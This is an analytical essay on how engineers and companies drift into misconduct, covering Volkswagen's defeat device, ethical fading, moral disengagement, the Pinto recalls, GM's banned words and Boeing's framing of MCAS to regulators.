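This is a fair reply, but it changes what "acceptable" means. NASA's booster group believed that flying with damaged O-rings was acceptable under NASA's rules, while the imagined Volkswagen engineers believe that cheating is acceptable even though the rules forbid it. Vaughan's mechanism explains the first belief, but we need another explanation for how people become comfortable with knowingly breaking rules.

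The record also shows little sign that engineers were comfortable with the software in the early years. Engineers took objections to the head of their department, and their supervisors backed them, which neither group would have done if they had regarded the software as ordinary. The 2012 order to destroy the explanatory document also suggests that people did not see the software as ordinary. Everyone at those meetings already knew what the document contained, so destroying it could only keep the information from someone else, whether a regulator or another part of Volkswagen.

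### Whether drift could explain part of the story

Kedrosky's hypothesis might still be right about what happened before May 2006. Volkswagen's engineers took the idea from Audi, and the 2017 statement does not explain how Audi's engineers arrived at it. The email connects the acoustic function with injecting fuel early, which makes a diesel engine quieter, so the name may reflect an innocent original purpose. Perhaps Audi's engineers first wanted a quieter engine, then found that the quieter settings raised emissions and turned them off for the test. That would be a gradual route to a defeat device, but someone would still have decided to treat the test differently from the road. It also would not explain why Volkswagen adopted the function after one of its engineers had called it cycle-beating.

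Drift fits the later years better. In 2006 employees questioned whether it was proper to design and activate a defeat device at all. In 2013, according to the statement, they were concerned specifically about expanding it with the steering-wheel check. This looks rather like the shuttle reviews. The existing device may have become the baseline, so only an addition to it seemed to need a decision.

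The same change could also have occurred if the engineers knew the whole device was illegal. Those who had lost the argument in 2006 may have seen no point in having it again. Objecting to the original device in 2013 would also have meant accusing colleagues, and possibly themselves, of several years of fraud. The steering-wheel check was harder to pass off as engine tuning, so employees who asked a superior to approve it may have wanted protection in case regulators found it.

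Drift is more plausible among newcomers, who found the software already in use, but it doesn't fit the one newcomer whose reaction is well documented. This supervisor joined Volkswagen only in October 2011 and headed engine development in 2012. When engineers explained the device to him, he ordered them to destroy the evidence, so he seems to have understood at once that it was dangerous.

Volkswagen employees may have grown steadily less worried about being caught without ever coming to believe that the device was legal. Regulators approved the cars for one model year after another, and nobody caught the company between 2009 and 2014. That record could have made discovery seem unlikely, much as flights that returned safely made O-ring erosion seem tolerable. This is only a conjecture, and testing it would require private messages from those years, some of which employees may have deleted.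 It also wouldn't explain why the fraud began. The engineers who objected in the autumn of 2006 had seen what was wrong before the first car was sold, and at least some of their colleagues then built the device anyway.

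## Ethical fading and moral disengagement

Psychologists have two main explanations for how people with ordinary consciences can go ahead with work like this. In ethical fading, a person stops noticing the moral side of a decision and sees only a technical, business or legal choice. An engineer in this state would be surprised to be asked whether the work was honest. In moral disengagement, the person sees that an act breaks their own standards but finds a way to avoid blaming themselves for it, so an engineer would already have an answer to that question.

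### How a moral question drops out of view

Tenbrunsel and Messick (2004), in *Ethical Fading*, traced the problem to self-deception, which lets people act in their own interest while falsely believing that they have kept to their principles. Tenbrunsel and Messick listed four things that make this easier. The examples below come from an imaginary engine department:

1. **Euphemism.** Engineers call code that weakens the emission controls a "calibration", and the word raises no moral question.
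2. **The slippery slope.** The team compares each version of the software only with the previous one, which was nearly as bad.
3. **Mistakes about causes.** The programmer thinks of the pollution as the work of the manager who released the code.
4. **The limits of one's own viewpoint.** An engineer whose bonus depends on the launch sincerely believes that the bonus has no effect on how they read the test results.

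Goals can have the same effect. In *Stumbling into bad behavior*, an opinion article, Max Bazerman and Ann Tenbrunsel argue that people busy with quarterly earnings or sales quotas may overlook conduct they would otherwise condemn. Tenbrunsel also told Notre Dame News that people expect to behave ethically, fail to, and afterwards believe that they did. If that is right, even an honest witness may not accurately report what they noticed at the time.

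The definition of ethical fading has become stricter since 2004. The people described then believe they have upheld their principles, which suggests that they at least thought about them. Tenbrunsel and Bazerman (2020), writing about negotiators, define fading as not seeing the ethical implications of a situation or action at all. Only the stricter definition clearly separates fading from disengagement.

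### Eight ways to switch off self-blame

The psychologist Albert Bandura held that people mostly behave well because they would condemn themselves if they didn't. *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues, 1996) describes how people can suspend this self-condemnation for particular acts. Bandura's *Selective Moral Disengagement* (2002) groups the mechanisms by what the person reinterprets. The thoughts in the last column are invented.

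| What the person reinterprets | Mechanism | What an engineer might think |
|---|---|---|
| The conduct | Moral justification | "Diesels are good for the climate, so we need to get them on the road." |
| The conduct | Euphemistic labelling | "This is test-bench optimisation." |
| The conduct | Advantageous comparison | "Other companies' cars are dirtier." |
| Their own part | Displacement of responsibility | "The head of department approved it." |
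| Their own part | Diffusion of responsibility | "I only wrote one function out of hundreds." |
| The harm | Ignoring or distorting consequences | "A little extra exhaust won't hurt anyone." |
| The victims | Dehumanization | "Complaints are just numbers in a spreadsheet." |
| The victims | Blaming the victim | "Anyone who buys a diesel knows that it pollutes." |

All eight mechanisms lead people to conclude either that the act was not really wrong or that somebody else was responsible for it. People disengage selectively, so an engineer who goes along with wrongdoing may still be scrupulous about expenses and kind to colleagues. ESMT Berlin's *Beyond "bad apples" and "crooked executives"* offers the theory as a third explanation of corporate scandals, alongside rogue employees and corrupt bosses. Fida (2024), in *The suspension of morality in organisations*, adds that whole organizations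 can disengage through excuses their members share.

Euphemism can contribute to both ethical fading and moral disengagement. A mild word can keep someone from noticing a moral question, or help them justify their conduct once they have noticed it, so a euphemism in an engineer's email does not show which happened. Evidence of concealment is more useful for telling the two apart. The instruction not to get caught, given at a Volkswagen meeting in 2006, is strong evidence against fading, at least among those present. It is compatible with disengagement, because someone can excuse a practice to themselves and still know that a regulator would punish it.

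### A fine that increased cheating

*Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation* (Tenbrunsel and Messick, 1999) provides the best-known experimental support for fading. It reports three studies of how inspections and penalties affect cooperation. Participants played managers in a polluting industry that had agreed to cut its emissions. Some learned that a company breaking the agreement risked a modest fine, while others faced no penalty. In the first two studies, participants who faced the fine cooperated less than those who faced no penalty.

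This is odd if people simply weigh costs and benefits, because even a small fine makes cheating less attractive. Tenbrunsel and Messick argue that the fine changed what kind of decision people thought they were making. People were more likely to treat keeping the agreement as an ethical matter when there was no fine, and more likely to see a business decision when there was one, which encouraged them to calculate whether cheating was worthwhile. If breaking the agreement saves an amount S, inspectors catch a cheat with probability p, and the fine is F, cheating pays whenever S is greater than p × F. Suppose cheating saves $100,000, inspectors catch one cheat in 20, and the fine is $200,000. The expected fine is only $10,000, and it would take a fine of more than $2 million to make cheating unprofitable.

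A later experiment complicates this account. In *Framing Effects in an Emissions Trading Experiment with Voluntary Compliance* (2011), participants reported their own "emissions", faced random inspections and paid fines for under-reporting. They complied less when the instructions described the task in environmental terms than when the wording was neutral. This result is hard to explain by saying that the fines had already turned both versions into a business decision, because then the wording should have had no effect.

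The 1999 studies also show only that a penalty can change how people see a choice, not how often this happens in companies. Volkswagen's task force presented an estimate of fines in 2014, which suggests business thinking. But supervisors then hid the device, so the estimate is not evidence that they had failed to see anything wrong.

### The Pinto recall office

Dennis Gioia, Ford's recall coordinator during the early Pinto fires, has given probably the most detailed description of fading by someone who thinks it happened to him. As a student he had protested against the Vietnam War and attacked the ethics of big business, and he joined Ford in 1972 hoping to change it from within. In *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics* (Gioia, 2013), an essay first published in 1992, he describes inheriting about 100 active recall campaigns. He picked out new cases by looking for frequent failures or a traceable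 cause, and the first reports of burning Pintos showed neither. Early in the job he lay awake wondering whether he had left someone at risk, but the worry soon wore off. He thought he could not do the work if he let such feelings in.

Then Gioia saw a burnt-out Pinto at a Ford depot and felt immediate revulsion. He put the car up for a recall vote with only five reports, though he normally wanted at least 20, according to Hidden Brain's *The Halo Effect*. His colleagues asked where the pattern was, and the office, including Gioia, voted 5–0 against a recall. In 1974 someone left an old engineering report on his desk. It explained that studs on the rear axle could puncture the fuel tank in a rear-end collision. Ford then tested rival small cars and found that their tanks ruptured at about 27.5 mph on average, compared with 25 mph for the Pinto. Gioia again voted against a recall.

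He explains his conduct through "scripts", mental routines people use to interpret a familiar situation and decide how to respond. Scripts save effort, and his office had far more reports than anyone could consider carefully. But his script for recalls included no ethical step, so he processed the Pinto like any other case.

The first vote only partly fits this explanation, because the harm to people did affect Gioia at the depot, before routine overrode his reaction. The second vote looks more like disengagement. Gioia compared Ford's car with rivals' cars that were nearly as bad, which is an example of advantageous comparison, and he also reasoned that people accept some risk when they drive. But these may have been good reasons. A company cannot recall every car with a possible fault, and the performance of similar cars is relevant to whether one of them is defective. A definition of disengagement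 that covered every reason for not acting would also cover every honest trade-off.

Gioia owned a Pinto the whole time and later sold it to his sister. This is better evidence than his memories because it is what he did at the time, and it is hard to reconcile with knowing indifference to the danger. But it doesn't show that an ethical question had faded, because someone who had thought carefully and concluded that the car was safe enough would have done the same. For years Gioia believed he had voted correctly. By the time of the essay he thought he should have done everything he could to get the cars off the road, though he conceded that this might be "revisionist history". Decades later he told Hidden Brain that he did not know whether he would vote differently without knowing what followed.

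The popular account of the Pinto case does not fit ethical fading, but it relies on a memo that, according to Hidden Brain, did not refer specifically to the Pinto. According to Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977), Ford delayed cheap improvements for eight years because of a cost-benefit analysis in this memo that put a price on human life. The analysis compared the $137 million cost of modifying 12.5 million vehicles, at $11 each, with $49.5 million in avoided deaths, injuries and burnt cars. It valued a life at $200,000, a figure borrowed from the federal safety agency. If Ford's managers decided on this basis, they knew people would die and judged the deaths cheaper than the repair. Gioia repeats the story, but his essay does not corroborate it, because he joined Ford two years after the car's launch and took the figures from the journalist who wrote *Pinto Madness*.

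In *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative* (1999), Lee and Ermann use original documents and interviews to argue that nobody at Ford ever made a "decision" to market an unsafe car. They argue that the Pinto was the routine outcome of separate departments working within the norms of their industry and its regulators. Their account resembles Vaughan's structural secrecy. It explains the first vote well, because Gioia's office had not yet seen the pre-launch crash tests, but it explains the second less well, because the office had seen them by then. Safety Research & Strategies' *A Tipping Point* (2016) attacked a more sympathetic account of the engineers, a New Yorker article by Malcolm Gladwell, for treating the public's demand for reasonably safe cars as unrealistic.

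### How far disengagement predicts misconduct

Research on moral disengagement relies less on single cases. Psychologists typically ask people how far they agree with excuses like those in the table, then compare the scores with behaviour. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Disengagement and Cyberbullying* pooled 38 results from 38,425 participants and found a correlation of 0.34 between the two. If both followed a bell curve, someone in the top half for disengagement would have about a 61% chance of being in the top half for cyberbullying, instead of 50%. The difference is real but a weak basis for predicting what any one person will do, and 33 of the 38 samples consisted of adolescents.

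Evidence from workplaces is more relevant. *Do ethics matter?*, a meta-analysis of what predicts voluntary helpfulness at work, found that helpfulness had a correlation of −0.34 with moral disengagement, though being unhelpful is very different from committing fraud. Ogunfowora, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) note in *Do moral disengagers experience guilt following workplace misconduct?* that people prone to disengagement also expect to feel less guilt, as Bandura's theory would predict.

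Moral disengagement questionnaires often measure a lasting tendency to accept excuses. Bandura described moral disengagement as a process that people apply to a particular act, and he objected to treating it as a character trait. A high score therefore cannot show that an engineer made excuses for a particular piece of software before writing it.

### Excuses, causes and lies

The excuse might also come after the misconduct. The engineers on trial in Braunschweig blamed their superiors. They may have eased their consciences this way at the time of the misconduct, or settled on it later as a defence, and they would say the same thing in either case. A correlation between moral disengagement and misconduct doesn't show which came first, since people who have already misbehaved have more need of excuses. Each may well lead to the other. *Withstanding moral disengagement* (2022), a study of employees,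 suggests that past misconduct leads to disengagement, which leads to further misconduct, except among people confident in their ability to regulate their own moral conduct.

Experiments can introduce the excuse before the harm. In 1975 Bandura and two colleagues asked students to punish other people's poor decisions with what the students believed were electric shocks. The students gave stronger shocks after overhearing an assistant describe the victims as animals, and when they shared responsibility for the shock with others. Both conditions were in place before the shocks, so they can't have been afterthoughts. The experiment supports two of the eight mechanisms, though in a setting very different from an engine department.

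Separating self-deception from lying is even harder. Someone who says they never saw an ethical issue may be telling the truth, may have persuaded themselves of it since, or may be protecting themselves. *Always the hero to ourselves* (Moore, 2016) describes an experiment in which people's beliefs about whether a recorded voice was their own depended on how they were feeling about themselves. The participants had little to gain by lying, so people can probably disown things sincerely. An employee facing prosecution has more to gain, so their claim of ethical fading deserves little weight on its own.

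### The Gino affair

Some of the most widely cited research on dishonesty relied on false data. In 2012 Francesca Gino of Harvard Business School and four co-authors, including Bazerman, reported that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed a declaration of honesty at the top instead of the bottom. The finding fit the theory of ethical fading, because signing first was supposed to bring ethics to mind before the temptation arose. In 2020 the five authors and two colleagues reported that they could not reproduce it. In 2021 the researchers who run the blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated data in one of the paper's studies, which used car-insurance records supplied by another co-author, Dan Ariely. Ariely denied fabricating the data, and the journal retracted the paper.

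In 2023 the same researchers presented evidence of tampering in another study in that paper and in three other papers Gino co-wrote, on creativity after cheating, authenticity, and professional networking. Journals also retracted those three. Harvard concluded that Gino committed research misconduct and revoked her tenure in 2025. She denies falsifying data.

Neither theory began with these papers. Gino had no part in the 1999 sanction studies, Bandura's experiments or Gioia's essay, but she co-wrote *Self-Serving Justifications*, which distinguishes between people whose attention drifts away from a violation and people who knowingly bend the rules. That distinction is still useful because it doesn't depend on her data.

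The failure of the signature study weakens the evidence for ethical fading more than the evidence for moral disengagement, because the study was one of the more direct tests of fading. If people have simply stopped noticing a moral question, a reminder should make them notice it again. Another famous finding about moral reminders has also failed to replicate. In a 2008 experiment by Nina Mazar, On Amir and Ariely, people who had tried to recall the Ten Commandments claimed to have solved an average of 1.45 fewer puzzles than people who had recalled books, apparently because they cheated less. When 19 laboratories repeated the experiment for a 2018 report, the people who recalled the commandments claimed an average of 0.11 more, a difference that could easily be chance.

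Gioia's version of the theory is consistent with these failures. He argued in 1992 that general codes of ethics would not work, because people don't connect them with any particular routine, and he recommended training that interrupts the routine. The objections at Volkswagen in 2006 came close to such an interruption, because they concerned one specific piece of software. At least for the people who heard them, failing to notice the moral question cannot be the main explanation.

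## Euphemism and technical framing in the development of Boeing's MCAS

An engineer at Volkswagen recognised the "acoustic function" as a way to cheat despite its mild name. Boeing employees also chose mild wording for MCAS, the software that could push the 737 MAX's nose down. They recorded that they did so because they expected the description to affect how the software was reviewed, a reason that had little to do with anyone's conscience.

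Euphemism can therefore change how people feel about an act, as Bandura thought, and also the category the act falls into. Regulated companies constantly sort things into categories, such as "new" or "modified". The category often determines which specialists look at a problem and what tests they demand, so a word can affect a review even if everyone who chose it knows exactly what it stands for.

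### Experiments on mild words

Research on the first effect goes back at least to 1974, when Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed 45 students films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars had been going. The average estimate was about 41 mph when the question used the word "smashed" and about 32 mph when it used "contacted", although everyone had watched the same films.

A name can also change what people do. Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross reported in 2004 that about two thirds of players cooperated in a game called the Community Game, but only about one third did when a game with the same rules and payoffs was called the Wall Street Game.

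In *Controlling the Narrative* (2021), Alexander Walker and colleagues tested the effect of euphemism on 1,906 people in the United States. Participants judged actions more favourably when a mild term replaced a harsh one, such as "enhanced interrogation" for "torture". A detailed description of the action weakened the effect but did not remove it. They also regarded the mild descriptions as largely truthful, and trusted people who used them more than they trusted liars.

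None of these volunteers had designed what they were judging. If details weaken a euphemism's effect, engineers who know a system well should be harder to mislead than a regulator who has seen a few slides about it. This is only an inference from laboratory results, but it is a reason to ask how Boeing's wording affected the people who received it as well as those who chose it.

### The words General Motors told staff to avoid

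The General Motors ignition-switch case shows how wording can matter to the way the law classifies a problem. In May 2014 the carmaker signed a consent order, a binding settlement, with the US car-safety regulator and paid a $35 million penalty for reporting the faulty switch too late. The switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut engine power and disabled the airbags.

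The order drew attention to a 2008 training presentation that listed 69 words and phrases for GM's staff to avoid in writing. Some were lurid, such as "Kevorkianesque" and "rolling sarcophagus", but the list also included "defect" and "safety". Staff were to replace "defect" with "does not perform to design".

A company can reasonably stop its engineers from comparing a car to a coffin. Having them avoid the word "defect" is more troubling, because American law gives a carmaker five working days to notify the regulator after it finds a safety-related defect. If nobody writes the word, the company can more easily put off deciding that it has found one.

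The existence of the list of forbidden words doesn't show that it caused anyone to miss the danger of the switch. Anton Valukas, a lawyer whom GM hired to investigate, put more weight on the engineers' classification of the stalling as a matter of "customer convenience", which allowed them to weigh a repair against its cost. For years they also failed to realise that the fault disabled the airbags. If they believed the "customer convenience" label, it may have done more harm than the list.

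### Why Boeing added MCAS

The fullest public account of MCAS is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation that collected an estimated 600,000 pages of records. Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The Boeing emails quoted in the report therefore deserve more weight than the Democrats' conclusions.

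In 2011 Airbus was selling a more fuel-efficient rival to the 737. Boeing thought it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it decided to put larger engines on the existing one. The 737 sits low, with only 17 inches between the old engines and the ground, so Boeing mounted the new ones higher and further forward. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Adding thrust with the nose already high could raise it further and bring the aircraft closer to a stall, in which the wings lose lift. In one manoeuvre that the FAA requires for certification, pilots also felt the control column slacken when it should have resisted smoothly.

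Boeing first considered small metal vanes on the wings, but these did not solve the problem, so it turned to software. When MCAS detected a high angle of attack, it pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail.

Each aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, alternating between flights. If that sensor wrongly indicated a high angle, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had already built a safer system of the same name for a US Air Force tanker. The tanker's version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and stopped when the pilot pulled back on the stick.

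Boeing also considered a cockpit light to show that MCAS had failed to activate, and a design memo from November 2012 includes a mock-up. The company later dropped the dedicated light and instead used the warning light for an older function called speed trim. With a dedicated light, pilots would at least have known that MCAS existed.

### "Hazardous" or "catastrophic"

Aircraft engineers classify failures by how much harm they could do. In FAA guidance, a "catastrophic" failure is one likely to kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, and no single broken part should be able to cause one. Calling an MCAS failure catastrophic would have made it very hard to justify relying on one sensor.

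On 1 November 2012 a Boeing engineer emailed two test pilots about simulator sessions in which the stabiliser moved without a command during a steep turn. One pilot, with help from a colleague, had recognised the problem and reacted in about four seconds. Another had taken more than ten seconds to switch off power to the stabiliser, and found the result "catastrophic".

The engineer then asked whether pilots trained on MCAS would react quickly enough to justify a rating of "hazardous", or whether Boeing should assume that some would not and "step up to catastrophic", the next category up. Boeing kept the "hazardous" rating for that extreme manoeuvre and rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", one category below "hazardous".

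In these ratings, Boeing assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds, as FAA guidance allowed. An international panel of regulators that reviewed the MAX after the crashes found no studies to support the guidance. Boeing also assumed that an unwanted activation would look like a runaway stabiliser, an emergency pilots already knew. But a faulty sensor also sets off several other alarms, and accident investigators found that Boeing had never tested how pilots would cope with all of them at once.

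Between 2015 and 2018 Boeing engineers repeated the ten-second result in six versions of an internal document, using the word "catastrophic" each time. At least four authorised representatives, Boeing employees who do certification work on the FAA's behalf, helped to prepare, review or approve these documents or received copies. As far as the committee could establish, nobody told the FAA. The two most senior managers of the MAX programme told the committee's staff that they had not known about the result.

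The engineers had called the failure "catastrophic", the most severe term in their technical vocabulary, so euphemism doesn't explain what went wrong. The finding may have seemed less serious because they attached it to a "slow reaction time scenario" and treated a four-second reaction as typical. No specific rule required Boeing to share the result.

### The 2013 decision to call MCAS an addition

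Boeing planned to sell the MAX as an aircraft that pilots of the previous 737 could fly after a short computer course. The FAA calls such training "differences training" and divides it into five levels, from A to E. Level B consists of lectures, videos or computer lessons, whereas level E requires a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself.

A lot of money depended on Level B. In 2011 Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots could not switch freely between the two models. The committee estimated that a simulator requirement would have cost Boeing nearly $400 million under that contract alone.

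On 4 May 2013, Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, sent senior colleagues a list of 14 open issues and risks. One was keeping the training to 16 hours or less at Level B, and one threat to that goal was an autopilot change that MCAS had made necessary.

On 21 May other employees met to discuss MCAS and opened an item about it in a company database. They described the problem as "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost". Airlines would have to change their manuals and training to cover it. The employees proposed looking into dropping the name MCAS and describing the software as "revised speed trim". Speed trim already moved the stabiliser automatically in some conditions, and pilots of older 737s knew about it.

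An employee summarised the outcome in an email on 7 June. "If we emphasize MCAS is a new function", it explained, there might be "greater certification and training impact". The group therefore settled on a plan:

1. Inside Boeing, employees would go on using the name MCAS.
2. Outside Boeing, they would describe it as an addition to speed trim.
3. They would make a presentation to the European regulator consistent with that description.
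4. They would ask an authorised representative whether the plan was acceptable.

The representative agreed, and the group closed the item on 27 June. According to the email, the plan would let them keep the name without the extra work from new training and longer maintenance manuals.

In 2020, Boeing told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that it had never hidden MCAS. The company wrote that employees had repeatedly mentioned MCAS by name to regulators and airlines and had expressly called it "new". It also pointed out that the group had decided to keep the name. The committee accepts that Boeing told regulators about MCAS, but replies that Boeing's letter left out the part of the plan about what to tell outsiders.

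The description was also technically accurate, since MCAS was part of the speed trim system. But it was misleading, because MCAS moved the stabiliser faster than speed trim did and for a different purpose: changing how the control column felt. The international panel thought that FAA specialists would probably have demanded an "issue paper", a formal document for unusual design questions, if they had fully understood this. The FAA wrote 88 issue papers on the MAX, but none was specifically about MCAS.

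The effect of closer scrutiny is harder to judge. In May 2015 an official in the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group, which decided on pilot training, listed six other systems on the MAX that might require more training, and thought one would definitely need a full flight simulator. Boeing satisfied the group about all six, and the FAA required no simulator training for any of them. A frank description of MCAS might have led to the same result. But an issue paper could have led to changes in the design, which would have helped more than an extra hour of training.

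### More power under the same name

MCAS originally operated only at high speed, in manoeuvres that airline passengers should never experience, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Then test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, so Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised its limit to 2.5 degrees.

Managers approved the redesign on the morning of 30 March 2016. A few hours later Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot, emailed the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew's manual. He wrote that MCAS was "completely transparent to the flight crew", meaning that pilots would not notice it, and that it operated only far outside normal conditions. An FAA official agreed without knowing about the redesign.

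The committee found no evidence that Forkner knew about the redesign either, although the timing looks bad. Teal and the programme's general manager, Keith Leverkuhn, said that someone should have told Forkner's team, but neither was sure that anyone had. The FAA official could end up with a false picture without anyone lying, because MCAS had kept its name while becoming much more powerful, so people could use the same word for different systems without realising it.

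Boeing says it repeatedly told the FAA about the wider range and that FAA staff saw the new version in flight tests. The international panel found that Boeing had failed to update the certification plans and some of the safety documents to describe the new version. Both accounts could be true, because different parts of the FAA dealt with the aircraft's design and with pilot training, and they did not share everything they knew. This is close to Vaughan's structural secrecy, except that Boeing had already planned how to describe MCAS to outsiders.

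### What engineers asked, and the answers they got

Several engineers noticed the weaknesses that later contributed to the crashes. One of them, an authorised representative, questioned MCAS's reliance on a single sensor in 2015. In June 2016, a test pilot found that MCAS kept cancelling his attempts to adjust the stabiliser, and the same engineer recommended that colleagues investigate. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published excerpts from the emails that followed.

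| Date | Question | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 17 December 2015 | Could the failure of one sensor mislead MCAS? | Boeing kept the single-sensor design. |
| 15 June 2016 | What happens if the angle-of-attack reading is wrong? | A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down at once. |
| 16 June 2016 | Is repeated activation a safety issue or a certification issue? | A colleague did not think it was safety, except that a pilot might fight MCAS and end up with the stabiliser badly out of position. |
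| 22 June 2016 | Could a false high reading set MCAS off? | A review meeting concluded that other systems would react too and there was "no need to redesign". |

The answer of 15 June was wrong, because in both crashes MCAS kept acting on false readings, more than 20 times on the Indonesian flight and four times on the Ethiopian one. The reply about safety is stranger, because the colleague described almost exactly how the crews would lose control but did not classify the problem as a safety issue.

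Participants in the meeting discussed the test pilot's complaint in similar terms, agreeing on an "easy fix" and noting that there was "no real requirement violation". It was reasonable to check the requirements, but an aircraft can meet every written requirement and still be dangerous. Boeing later told the FAA that its engineers and test pilots had considered repeated activation and judged it no worse than a single one. It had not recorded this reasoning in the formal certification documents, so a regulator who read only those could not have challenged it.

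The engineers who raised these questions wanted to know whether the design was safe. The published emails contain no sign that anyone threatened them, though Boeing's schedule pressured everyone who worked on the MAX.

### What the technical pilots told the regulator

Forkner's team wrote manuals and dealt with the FAA about pilot training. In 2013 he listed as one of the MAX's "Ground Rules" that training could go no higher than Level B. In December 2014 he told a colleague that if Boeing lost Level B, the blame would land "squarely on my shoulders".

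In July 2014, while discussing checklists for a different system, Forkner suggested to a colleague that they "sell" an action as a "very intuitive basic pilot skill". The colleague feared that the skill was no longer intuitive for younger pilots or those who relied too much on automation. "Probably true", Forkner replied, but the Level B requirement had limited their options. He apparently doubted the description he wanted to use, which is stronger evidence of knowing misdirection than a bland phrase alone would be.

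That same month Forkner and a colleague gave Southwest a presentation with two slides about MCAS, so he wasn't trying to keep its existence secret from everyone at that stage.

On 15 November 2016, three months after the FAA had provisionally approved Level B, Forkner sent the messages that later made him notorious. He told another technical pilot, Patrik Gustavsson, that MCAS was now active at low speed and was "running rampant" in the simulator, then wrote that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Gustavsson answered that it was not a lie, because nobody had told the two of them.

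The word "unknowingly" in this exchange supports Forkner's claim that his earlier statements were honest. But if he understood by then that MCAS worked at low speed, he also knew that the FAA's training group had the wrong information. In January 2017 he asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the tables of differences between the two models. In July the FAA published its final training report without mentioning MCAS.

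In 2019, Forkner's lawyer offered another interpretation, that Forkner had been complaining about a malfunctioning simulator. This is possible, since engineers were still correcting the simulator, but his remark about the regulators makes more sense if he thought the real aircraft had changed.

Forkner also worked hard to dissuade airlines from training pilots more than the FAA required. In June 2017 he told one airline that, once the engines had started, the only difference in procedure between the models involved the landing-gear handle. The same month, he called Lion Air's staff "idiots" in a private message because the airline might want simulator training. A Lion Air MAX crashed in October 2018. The messages show contempt and commercial pressure, but they do not show that Forkner believed the aircraft was unsafe.

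### The case against Forkner and the case against Boeing

A grand jury indicted Forkner in October 2021. The judge threw out two of the six counts before trial, and in March 2022 a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, acquitted him of the remaining four, all for wire fraud, after less than two hours of deliberation. The defence argued that Boeing's engineers had kept the redesign from him and that he was a scapegoat.

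Boeing had by then admitted the deception in its 2021 agreement, in which the U.S. Department of Justice described it as misleading statements, half-truths and omissions. One would expect half-truths if the technical pilots had applied an accurate description to things it didn't cover.

The settlement came to just over $2.5 billion, of which less than a tenth was a criminal fine. Most of the rest was compensation for airlines that lost money while regulators grounded the MAX, according to AIN (2021), an aviation trade publication. The fine matched the estimated saving on simulator training. Compensation and lost sales probably deterred Boeing more than the fine did.

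The U.S. Department of Justice revived the case in 2024 because, according to its plea offer, Boeing had failed to design and enforce an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal partly because of how the outside monitor would be chosen.

Under the agreement that replaced it in 2025, Boeing promised to pay or invest more than $1.1 billion, including money for victims' families and for its own compliance work. O'Connor dismissed the charge that November, though he disagreed with the government's decision to drop it (Wicho, 2025, *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio*). The dismissal is "without prejudice", which allows prosecutors to bring the charge again, but the U.S. Department of Justice has agreed not to as long as Boeing complies with the agreement.

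In March 2026 the Fifth Circuit left the dismissal in place, and no court has convicted Boeing or any of its employees over MCAS.

### Misjudgement, fading or concealment

Much of the design work is consistent with honest misjudgement. Engineers discussed repeated activation openly, and those who dismissed the danger gave technical reasons. Teal approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. This reflects badly on how Boeing ran the programme, but he can hardly be accused of hiding a weakness he did not know about. Keeping a single sensor after the 2012 test and the 2015 question may still have been reckless. That depends on how seriously the decision-makers took those warnings, which the published emails don't establish.

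The second possibility is ethical fading, in which people think about a problem in technical categories and stop asking whether passengers might die. The June 2016 emails resemble this, particularly the reply that described a pilot fighting MCAS and then set the danger aside. But the engineers had asked explicitly about safety, so it was still under consideration. Their colleagues may simply have overestimated pilots. Under either explanation, people would sincerely give the wrong answer and hide nothing from one another, so we can't tell from the emails which is right. It would help to know whether anyone at the June meeting thought about the ten-second test.

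The evidence of knowing concealment is stronger for Boeing's handling of training than for the design of MCAS. The employees who met in 2013 understood that "new function" would attract attention, and they chose their wording to avoid it. They used one description with colleagues and another with outsiders, so the euphemism can't have misled them. But they also recorded the plan in a company database and asked an authorised representative to approve it, which people planning a fraud don't usually do. They may have seen the plan as ordinary advocacy for the company's product. The committee concluded that it was "difficult to know" whether Boeing's later silence towards pilots was deliberate deception or poor judgement.

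I would call the 2013 plan a deliberate attempt to limit scrutiny, but on the available evidence I would not call it fraud. The case for fraud is much stronger from November 2016, when at least two people apparently had reason to correct what the FAA believed. Boeing has admitted that they deceived the agency, although a jury acquitted Forkner.

The wording may also have had a different effect on people who came to it later. The people who wrote the 2013 plan knew why they had chosen "addition to speed trim", but a new manager or an FAA reviewer would have taken it as a plain technical fact. After a congressional hearing in October 2019, when both aircraft had already been lost, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, still described MCAS in writing as an extension of speed trim, and he may well have believed it.

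## Whether small steps lead people further than large ones

Boeing more than quadrupled the distance MCAS could move the stabiliser in a single redesign, but people caught in wrongdoing more often describe starting small. *The slippery slope of dishonesty* (Engelmann and Fehr, 2016) recounts that Bernard Madoff, who ran an enormous investment fraud, told his secretary that people begin by taking a little and get comfortable, and "before you know it, it snowballs into something big". That account suits a fraudster because it implies that he never decided to commit a large fraud.

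In incremental commitment, a series of steps, each slightly larger than the last, draws someone into serious wrongdoing. The usual argument for its power goes like this:

1. People judge each step against the last one they accepted, so no step looks large.
2. Anyone who has taken one step finds the next hard to refuse, because refusing would amount to admitting that the last one was wrong.
3. A gradual scheme can therefore recruit people whom an abrupt demand would repel.

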